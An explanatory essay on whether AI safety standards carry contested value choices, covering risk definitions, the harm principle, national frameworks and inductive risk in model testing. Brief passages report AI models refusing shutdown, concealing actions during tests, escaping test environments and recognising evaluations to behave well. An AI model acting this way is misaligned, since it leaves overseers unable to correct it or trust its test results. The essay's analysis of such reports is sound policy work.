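# Are AI safety standards value-neutral, or do they carry contested value choices?

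## What would it mean for an AI safety standard to be value-neutral?

AI safety standards are rules about how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence, meant to keep it from doing harm. Some are content norms, which govern what an AI system may say or show, for example on politics, religion, sex or hate speech. Others are catastrophic-risk standards, which are laws, codes and company policies for preventing very large harms, such as mass deaths. Critics often accuse the people who write content norms of imposing one group's values on everybody else. They accuse the people who write catastrophic-risk standards of this less often, and the usual explanation is that nobody wants a catastrophe. Whether that explanation holds depends on what goes into these standards besides the wish to avoid catastrophe.

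A company might tell its chatbot that, when a user asks whether Jesus rose from the dead, it should describe what Christians believe and what historians make of the sources, without taking a side. A devout Christian may complain that this turns the central event of history into one opinion among several, and an atheist may complain that it gives a miracle the same standing as ordinary evidence. Changing the rule to please one of them would displease the other more, and both can ask who gave a software company the right to decide how millions of people hear the question discussed.

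Suppose another rule says the same chatbot must not help anyone make a biological weapon. The Christian and the atheist both want to live, and neither has to give up any belief to accept the rule. Someone who wants to spread a plague will object, but few people would give the objection much weight. The political philosopher Alan Patten offers a reason why in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He argues that the state owes people a fair opportunity to pursue their own idea of a good life, and that an idea hostile to other people's opportunity has no claim to the same treatment. He also describes public services, such as police and firefighting, that nearly everyone values whatever else they believe. A city that sends a fire engine to a synagogue is not favouring Judaism, because it would also send one to a mosque or a chess club. On its face, the rule against biological weapons is more like the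 fire service than like the rule about the resurrection.

### The kinds of catastrophic-risk standard

Most catastrophic-risk standards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which US laws identify mainly by the amount of computing power that went into training them. The standards take four main forms:

- Statutes are binding laws. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one for frontier models, with provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.
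- Codes of practice spell out how to comply with a more general law. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company which follows it is obeying the EU's AI Act, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained.
- Company safety frameworks are a developer's own written procedures for finding and reducing catastrophic risks.
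- Technical standards are specifications that expert committees negotiate, often through ISO and IEC, two worldwide federations of national standards bodies.

The forms depend on one another. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the thinking behind the law, which is that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and public bodies then check the companies' claims. Under the European code, companies also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, CSET notes, although they must set the level in advance and cannot loosen it when a release date approaches. A reader who wants to know how safe is safe enough will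 therefore often find that the law refers to a company document, which in turn refers to a technical standard.

### Risk, safety and the word "unacceptable"

Engineers and regulators mostly use "risk" for a combination of two things: how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines it that way. In many technical fields the combination is plain multiplication:

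risk = probability × severity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report of 1975. If analysts measure severity in deaths, multiplying severity by probability gives the expected number of deaths. An accident with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 5,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths a year, and so does an accident with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing five million.

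The formula ranks these two accidents as equal. Someone who would pay far more to prevent the larger one is rejecting the assumption that the badness of a disaster grows in proportion to the number of deaths, not making an arithmetic mistake. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* (2018) identifies the scale for severity and the comparison of damage to health with damage to the environment as points where values enter the standard notion of risk. In *Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2010) rejects both the view that physical facts fix the size of a risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. He concludes that risk is "both fact-laden and value-laden", and that the main task is to distinguish the two components.

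Calling something safe also requires a judgment about whether its risk is acceptable. Modern definitions of safety go back to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which came out of a US National Academy of Sciences study. Harold Davis wrote in *Public safety* (1976), a Physics Today editorial about the book, that scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety; "they can only measure or estimate risk". In his account, the public or its representatives then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and that decision makes a thing safe or unsafe.

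Later definitions express the same idea with different adjectives. ISO/IEC (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 2014 edition changed this to freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The UN's aviation agency, as quoted in DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority?*, defines safety by reference to "an acceptable level" of possible harm. Carmakers speak of the "absence of unreasonable risk", which the engineer Philip Koopman (2025) considers too weak because he reads it as meaning only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. For AI, Ibrahim Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, proposes freedom from unacceptable risk of harm "caused by the use of AI". None of these definitions equates safety with the absence of danger. ISO/IEC warn that the public often understands "safety" that way, and advise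 drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

Measuring a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable. Suppose testers could establish, far more precisely than they actually can, that releasing a model adds a one in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Nobody could decide whether to release the model from that number alone. They would also want to know what the model is good for, who would benefit and who could be harmed in the attack. ISO/IEC describe tolerable risk as the level people accept "based on the current values of society", and include cost effectiveness among the factors that can determine it. Habli calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one, and thinks any decision about it has to consider to whom the risk is acceptable and given what other considerations. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that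 the decision should take into account the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed. For an engineered pandemic, that would include everyone alive, most of whom cannot vote in California.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that LegiScan lists as introduced on July 23, 2026 and pending in committee, explicitly defines protection against catastrophe as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who applied this definition might have to weigh earlier cancer treatments for some people against a small chance of an epidemic for all. The definition requires the auditor to consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the risk, but it doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk.

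Some philosophers think that all these definitions confuse safety with acceptable risk. Climbing Everest in the 1920s was not safe, yet the climbers found the risk acceptable because they badly wanted to reach the summit. On this view, safety should mean a low probability of losing something valuable, whatever the benefits. That would make "safe" less dependent on what people want, but somebody would still have to judge which losses count and how low a probability is low enough. In a well-known engineering ethics textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger instead limit which judgments of acceptability count. The Online Ethics Center reports that they call a thing safe only if people fully know its risks and find them acceptable by "settled value principles". This rules out judgments based on ignorance or a passing mood, but two well-informed people with different settled principles could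 still disagree about whether something is safe.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

A person who calls a safety standard neutral might mean that it follows from facts alone. Such a standard would contain no value judgment, that is, no judgment about what is good, bad, fair or important which facts alone do not settle. If the definitions above are right, no safety standard of any kind meets this test, because to call a risk unacceptable is to make a value judgment. But the same is true of standards for stepladders and lifts, and few people complain that a stepladder standard imposes an ideology. So the discovery that an AI standard does not rest on facts alone is correct and not very interesting. (Whether even the estimate of a risk can be free of values is a separate dispute. Critics have often accused risk assessors of "hidden" values that make them too ready to accept danger, as the Stanford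 Encyclopedia of Philosophy records.)

A more modest claim is that people with different values could all accept the reasons for the standard. Patten discusses a closely related idea, "neutrality of justification", which a policy breaches when the fundamental reason for it is a judgment about the worth of a particular way of life. The rule against biological weapons passes this test easily. Patten also shows the test's weakness with an example in which legislators make the majority's church official because they expect citizens to respect the government more, not because they believe the church's doctrines. Their reason favours no creed, yet an established church is the standard example of a state taking sides. Similarly, an AI company might offer a safety reason that everybody accepts in the abstract for a rule that happens to suit the company, so a good reason for having some rule does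 not settle whether this particular rule is fair.

"Neutral" can also mean that the standard affects everyone equally, but hardly any policy does. Patten points out that even protecting basic liberties makes it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish, since people are free to leave them, and liberals do not think they owe anyone compensation for that. A rule that makes chatbots cautious about virology hinders a vaccine researcher more than someone who uses the chatbot for recipes. This is not enough to condemn the rule, but it indicates who has most reason to ask for a justification. Patten prefers to ask whether the state accommodates rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. A council that opens a field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game. A limit on catastrophic risk would probably pass that test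 too, because it can apply to everybody in the same words, but people would still disagree about where to set it.

No standard can be based on facts alone, and equal effects are too much to demand of any law. The meaning of "value-neutral" most worth testing is therefore that a standard can be justified to people with different values.

### Shared values and contested ones

If justifiability is the test, we need to know whether a value judgment inside a standard is contested, meaning that informed and reasonable people disagree about it. A hospital rule that surgeons must wash their hands rests on the judgment that it is bad for patients to die of infections, and patients don't experience that as an imposition. The rule against biological weapons rests on the judgment that mass death is bad and that preventing it matters more than the freedom of people who would use such weapons. A standard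 can contain many values like these without giving anyone grounds to challenge the right to impose them.

The word "reasonable" prevents a cult that wants the world to end from making it an open question whether mass death is bad. But people can also use the word to dismiss their opponents, so a drafter who finds that all reasonable people agree with them should probably check whom they have excluded.

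Agreement on a standard's purpose also doesn't settle its details. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, but people still disagree about whether the speed limit on their street should be 20 or 30 miles an hour. In AI policy, Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which included discrimination and bias among the harms that safety covers, with SB 1047, a California bill that focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang observed that although both documents were about safe AI, a model that satisfied one might fail the other.

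People who agree that nobody should make a plague can still disagree about five things that a drafter has to settle before a company can follow the rule and an inspector can check it. The first is how much risk may remain, since a model that knows biology will always give a would-be attacker some help. The second is which harms count, which might be only mass deaths in a single attack or might also include damage that builds up slowly and has no single culprit. The third is whether a safety team with a limited budget should first address a pandemic that would kill a tenth of humanity or a much less likely one that would kill everybody. The fourth is how much interference with legitimate research to accept, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as people planning an attack, and a model that refuses the attackers will refuse some of the researchers. The fifth is which capabilities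 are hazardous. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, counts help with a biological weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", so explaining what is already in the textbooks does not count, however useful an attacker might find the explanation.

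## Do rules against catastrophe differ in kind from rules about content?

Disputes over detail do not by themselves make catastrophic-risk standards the same kind of rule as content norms. Tax law also has many contested details, but it is still a different kind of law from a ban on blasphemy. Someone who thinks rules against catastrophe differ in kind can admit that people disagree about thresholds and definitions, and still point to four features that rules about speech seem to lack.

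### Everybody needs to survive

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power to protect them cannot farm, trade or study, because they cannot count on keeping the results or even on staying alive. Though they disagree about a great deal, they all have a reason to want peace. John Rawls made a related point in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used the term "primary goods" for things a rational person wants whatever else that person wants, such as liberties, opportunities and income. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he argued that people with different religions and philosophies can reach an "overlapping consensus", in which they support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. The rule against biological weapons looks like an ideal candidate for such a consensus, since a Christian and an atheist could both accept it.

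This is a good argument for some protection against mass death, but it does not establish how much. People drive to work although driving kills, and soldiers and missionaries risk their lives for things they value more. Income and opportunity are also on Rawls's list, so a rule that holds back a useful model to make a disaster less likely may trade one primary good for another. Rawls ranks basic liberties, which include freedom from physical assault, ahead of income, but that ranking doesn't settle how likely a disaster must be before preventing it justifies a large loss of income.

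Hobbes also concluded that a sovereign who has to keep the peace must judge which doctrines endanger it and decide who examines books before publication. Most people who now appeal to survival would not want to go that far, but Hobbes needed only one further premise to get from physical security to censorship, that bad doctrines cause civil wars. So a shared wish to survive can keep rules against catastrophe separate from rules about content only if people also agree about what threatens survival.

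### A short list of prohibitions

Content norms affect millions of ordinary conversations because they govern how a chatbot talks about abortion, a war or a prophet. A catastrophic-risk standard names a few outcomes to prevent and otherwise seems to leave people free to live as they choose, whether as a monk or a professional gambler.

That is true of the outcomes, but no company can comply with "cause no pandemic" directly, and an inspector who waits for a breach will be too late to prevent it. Drafters therefore regulate earlier steps by requiring companies to test models, restrict access to them or block certain answers. These measures also affect biologists and students who will never hurt anyone.

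Rules about content can also be a short list of prohibitions. A rule that no AI system may produce sexual images of children is about content, yet it prescribes no way of life and nearly everyone accepts it. So rules about catastrophe are not the only ones that are easy to justify to people with different values.

### Protection that crosses borders

Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Preventing a pandemic is a public good for the whole world. Most content norms are easier to keep local. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States does not, and each can mostly keep its own rule. But if one country lets a company release a model that helps terrorists make a plague, strict rules elsewhere give little protection. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), says that global public goods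 of this sort depend on the weakest link. The eradication of smallpox was one, since it required success in the last country with a case.

The cross-border argument is probably the best reason for a common standard, but it is no reason to expect agreement on what the standard should contain. Everybody gets roughly the same amount of a global public good, so a country that would accept more risk for faster growth has to live with the same danger as a country that would accept less. Someone who dislikes how a chatbot discusses religion can often switch to another, but people who lose the argument over catastrophe rules can't choose a different risk of a pandemic, which makes disagreement about those rules more serious.

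### Statements that rival governments have signed

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed, though they would be unlikely to agree on what a chatbot should say about Taiwan. Their agreement is evidence that concern about catastrophe extends across ideologies. But the declaration also allowed for each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

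Later statements are weaker evidence. China did not sign the ministerial statement that followed a May 2024 summit in Seoul, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the one from Paris in February 2025. The latest statement came from New Delhi in February 2026, at a summit that *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes as the fourth in the series. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) counted 86 countries among the signatories. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) later put the number at 89, plus the EU, and noted that every G7 member had signed. The list in *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (NewsX, 2026) includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. China endorsed the text even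 though, according to TIME, it was almost absent from the summit.

Roughly three times as many countries signed the New Delhi declaration as signed at Bletchley, but their 89 signatures shouldn't be counted as support for a rule against catastrophe. The declaration contains no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah reported, and critics quickly called it too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The declaration's seven themes include skills, access to AI, scientific research and economic growth. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

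Even a firm prohibition can leave a lot undecided. Nearly every state has joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but its members have never agreed on a system for verifying compliance.

### The long argument over "harm"

The four arguments support a rule against catastrophes, but they don't settle which outcomes count as catastrophes, how much risk of them is acceptable, or how much to give up to prevent them. Philosophers and lawyers have had a very similar debate about the word "harm".

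John Stuart Mill proposed in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The appeal was much like that of a rule against catastrophe, since people who disagree about sin, such as a Catholic and a libertine, still both object to theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* calls Mill's answer the best-known attempt to find a principled limit to law, and describes the search for such limits as "an elusive task".

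Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as harm. A broken leg is a harm, but Mill also counted theft and unwarranted invasions of liberty. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* argues that once harm includes more than bodily injury, it is hard to limit the definition without being arbitrary or relying on "highly disputable values". *Harm Principles* points out that the literature contains many harm principles, and that many objections to "the" harm principle apply to only some of them.

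Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) is perhaps the most careful attempt to repair the idea. Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests, and gave legislators maxims for setting aside minor harms and accounting for probability. But he conceded that when important interests conflict, a legislator has to compare them by "his own fallible judgment". Harcourt's *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) quotes that concession and describes what happened when everybody learned to argue from harm.

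In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut down their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Mayor Richard Daley said that people were voting for home values, children and the elderly, and supporters of the closures did not call drinking immoral. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon likewise opposed pornography because of the harm it does to women, not because it was immoral. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who struck down the ordinance she proposed in Indianapolis, accepted that pornography harms women but treated the harm as proof of its power as speech, which the Constitution protects. Campaigners for drug reform once called marijuana use a victimless crime, but by the 1990s they emphasised the harms of the war on drugs.

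Mill's harm principle excludes any law against conduct that harms nobody else. Harcourt argues that it had stopped excluding anything, because people could make a serious argument from harm about practically every moral offence. Legislators then had to decide which harms were worse, without any guidance from the principle.

"Safety" can be treated the same way. Wang calls AI safety a ["boundary object"](), an idea loose enough that different communities can cooperate around it without agreeing on a definition.

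Wang recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, went to the Bletchley summit and asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?"

People can also stretch a category by claiming that one thing leads to another. New York's mayor Rudolph Giuliani defended strict enforcement against graffiti by calling graffiti and murder "part of the same continuum". A regulator could similarly argue that false news is a catastrophic risk because it would weaken a country's response to a pandemic, and some standards already list harmful manipulation among the most serious hazards. Law and Religion Forum's *On Mill's Influence on Constitutional Law* (2021) describes both "harm-creep" and "harm-shrink", and argues that whether a harm claim succeeds tends to depend on who holds cultural power. On this view, it would be better to admit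 that a dispute is moral, because the losers "would at least lose honestly".

The comparison with AI is imperfect. "Catastrophe" is harder to stretch than "harm" because it implies great size, and no one would define it to include a chatbot being rude. The long dispute over Mill also didn't put the law against murder in doubt. Harcourt's cases concern bars, pornography and drugs, where people already disagreed. The history suggests that people will agree about the plainest cases, but that the word "catastrophe" will give them little help in deciding how much further a rule should reach.

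### China puts both under one heading

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese regulators apply it to political content as well as to weapons. Since November 2025 China has had a national standard for public services that generate text, images and other media. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 safety risks. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power and including harm to the national image. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No item mentions weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over AI.

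The testing instructions are just as specific. Companies should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the socialist-values group, and update it at least weekly. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. Companies also need a set of questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoids politics would not do well.

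TC260, the committee that administers this standard, also publishes a broader guide to AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 1.0 (2024) put threats to "ideological security" in the same classification as cognitive warfare, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 edition went further into weapons and loss of control. They add that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and they think this is unlikely to change. A researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the 2025 edition was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (China Daily, 2025).

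The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk and for prompt action against risks to human survival. It also cites reports of models that refused to shut down, hid what they had done during tests or broke out of test environments into real systems. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

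The new edition lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Wang observed in 2024 that Americans who see AI as a contest with China regard controls on chip exports as a safety measure, since they limit who can build frontier systems. Washington and Beijing can therefore disagree about whether the same policy makes AI safer.

A defender of the difference in kind can correctly reply that censorship does not become a safety measure because a government calls it one, but this doesn't quite settle the Chinese case. The nineteenth-century Taiping civil war killed perhaps 20 million people or more. An official who believed that subversive talk leads to such wars could defend the list of forbidden content on Hobbes's grounds, as a way to prevent mass death. There are good reasons to reject this defense, including how convenient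 the belief is for a ruling party, but they concern the causes of civil war and the value of free speech, and they don't follow from the definition of a catastrophe.

### Britain and the United States redraw the line

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Britain thus excluded some work on content from AI security but kept the part that hardly anyone disputes.

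In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Lutnick wanted CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

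In July 2025 the White House told NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, to revise its voluntary guide to AI risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision was still in progress in August 2026.

The administration removed some content concerns and added others, so these changes did not simply keep the work on catastrophes and drop the contested content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a list of tasks from March, includes both the deletions and an instruction to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points and censorship. In July 2025 President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a test of "ideological neutrality". Publishing an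 evaluation is much milder than banning an answer, and a government may have good reason to want to know whether a foreign chatbot spreads propaganda, but such an evaluation is still work on content.

CAISI's work on dangerous capabilities has grown. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI would evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had reined in the unit as national-security concerns grew. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites that report, defends CAISI as a trusted resource for American developers, and praises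 its work on security flaws in Chinese models. So even officials who agree that these capabilities need testing can disagree about who should test them.

### Three positions that remain

Catastrophic-risk standards would differ in kind from content norms only if they all had some feature that every content norm lacks. The wish to survive, the short list of prohibitions, the cross-border effects and the signatures are not such features. A difference in kind is still plausible for the instruction not to help anyone commit mass murder, but no actual standard consists of that instruction alone.

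The difference may also be one of degree. Under this view, rules against catastrophe rest on more widely shared values than most content norms do, and agreement fades gradually as the harm becomes smaller or less likely, or the remedy more expensive. This fits the history of the harm principle fairly well, but it doesn't explain why governments that otherwise disagree list some of the same dangers. Biological and chemical weapons appear both in TC260's first framework and in Lutnick's priorities for CAISI, while "ideological security" appears only in the Chinese document.

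The recurring items suggest an agreed core with a contested edge, and this view fits the evidence best so far. The core includes the ban on sexual images of children as well as rules against catastrophe, and it may include some everyday rules. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. If that is right, some catastrophe rules are more contested than some ordinary ones, and content norms and catastrophic-risk standards both contain a mix of agreed and contested values. How much of a given standard belongs to the core then depends on what its drafters have added to the prohibition on mass murder.

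## Can evidence alone show that an AI model is safe enough?

Whether an AI model could help people make biological weapons is a question of fact, but philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can answer such questions without making value judgments. The dispute is about inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. It matters for safety standards because nearly everyone agrees that models should not help people make these weapons, so drafters might hope to leave the disputed part of a standard to scientists, who would test each model and report whether it is dangerous.

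### Rudner's argument

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Checking a drug for a lethal amount of poison, for example, calls for much stronger evidence than checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

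Heather Douglas revived the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her cases was research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined liver slides from the same laboratory rats three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that a danger is missed. Later readers see only the totals and treat them as data. AI testers also have to classify borderline results. If a model gives a would-be attacker four correct steps and a fifth that would ruin the experiment, the testers have to decide whether to record that as help.

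In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help determine how much evidence scientists demand, but may not replace evidence. For example, a tester can ask for more trials because a mistake would kill people, but it is dishonest to pass a model because the company needs the revenue.

### How two careful evaluators can disagree

Suppose testing leaves a probability p that a model can help someone build a weapon. An evaluator can hold the model back or release it. Holding back a harmless model is a false alarm, with a cost F in lost benefits. Releasing a dangerous one is a missed danger, with a cost M. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of holding the model back is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of releasing it is p × M. Holding it back is the cheaper choice when

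p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 100, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. If M is 10, it is 1/11, or about 9%. Two evaluators who both read the data correctly and agree that p is 3% will still reach opposite verdicts if one thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is 10 times as bad.

They will also disagree about when to stop testing. Imagine that both start with a 20% suspicion that the model has the dangerous ability, and that each independent test would reveal the ability half the time if it were there. Every clean result lowers the suspicion:

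| Clean tests in a row | Remaining probability of danger | Evaluator with M = 10 | Evaluator with M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 1 | 11% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2 | 5.9% | Release | Hold back |
| 3 | 3.0% | Release | Hold back |
| 4 | 1.5% | Release | Hold back |
| 5 | 0.8% | Release | Release |

One evaluator is satisfied after two clean tests and the other wants five, but they agree at the top and bottom of the table. People who conclude from Rudner that safety findings are just opinions overlook this agreement. Given strong enough evidence, anyone whose values fall within this range would reach the same verdict, and better tests would get them there sooner.

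Real AI tests are less informative than these imaginary ones. The initial 20% would be a guess, and the tests would probably not be independent. If a model can recognise a test and behave well because of it, five clean results may provide little more evidence than one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

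### Reporting only the probability

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report p and let whoever makes the decision supply F and M. Jeffrey also pointed out that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and the harm from being wrong about it depends on the decision. For example, an AI company might use one finding to decide both whether to offer a model through a service it monitors and whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which it could never take back.

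Weather forecasting works this way. The forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, and the farmer and the wedding planner make their own arrangements. Rudner anticipated this reply and objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. His objection seems hasty, since a person can be 30% confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. Douglas's slides are a more serious problem, because somebody has to classify them before anyone can calculate a probability.

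Weather forecasters can check their percentages against thousands of past days, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check against. Even a model's abilities are hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The interval is wide even though testers can time and mark the tasks, and the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster is much harder to measure.

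In June, METR (2026) ran the later Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This may well have been the right judgment, but it is quite different from simply reporting a probability, which is the role Jeffrey gives scientists.

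Companies often describe risk in words instead of numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as low instead of very low, though it allowed that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. In its August report, Anthropic also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring findings can add up to a very reassuring one, but only if they are reasonably independent, and somebody has to judge whether they are. A reader who would accept at most a 1% chance of such misalignment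 also needs to know whether "very unlikely" means 2% or 0.02%.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has proposed that scientists state their uncertain assumptions openly and report results as conditionals. A tester might write that a model is safe to release if attackers have no more skill than a biology graduate and if a partly correct answer does not count as help. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung recommends this only for the few assumptions that are both important and hard to settle. Doing it for every assumption would produce too many conditionals for anyone to use. Researchers would also have to choose which alternatives to mention, and Dung thinks that choice requires value judgments.

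### Standards internal to science

Isaac Levi defended the scientist differently in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960). He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought they could do so by rules of inference that serve the search for truth, regardless of the practical consequences. For example, particle physicists will not announce a new particle unless chance alone would produce so strong a signal only about once in 3.5 million tries. No lives depend on the announcement, and a physicist can follow this shared convention without consulting anyone's ethics.

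Levi's reply works fairly well for a discipline with settled methods, especially if a false belief does no harm before it is corrected. Research on whether humans could lose control of AI is not yet such a discipline. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

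Levi also distinguished believing a hypothesis from acting on it, and releasing a model is an action. Suppose a drafter tried to avoid the ethical question by clearing every model with p below 5%, because 5% is a familiar figure in statistics. By the formula above, that rule implies that a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if the drafter never considered the comparison.

### Separating assessment from management

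Regulators have their own version of Jeffrey's proposal. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment (estimating the size of a risk) from risk management (deciding what to do about it). Assessors would handle the science, and managers would weigh the costs and the politics. World trade rules on food safety also rely on scientific risk assessment.

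The committee recognized that assessment requires judgment. Toxicologists who give rats high doses of a chemical must estimate what low doses do to people, and the evidence often fits several estimation methods. The Red Book therefore recommended written guidelines for choosing among plausible inferences, so that assessors would not make up the rules case by case. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate institution.

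A second committee revised the scheme in *Understanding Risk* (1996). It worried that analysts could carefully answer a question that didn't help the people facing the risk or the officials deciding what to do about it. It recommended that analysis and public deliberation inform each other throughout, beginning with how to frame the problem. An AI company might ask whether its model adds to the risk of an attack that rival models already pose, while people living near a likely target might care about the total risk. The company can't decide which question to answer just by testing its model better.

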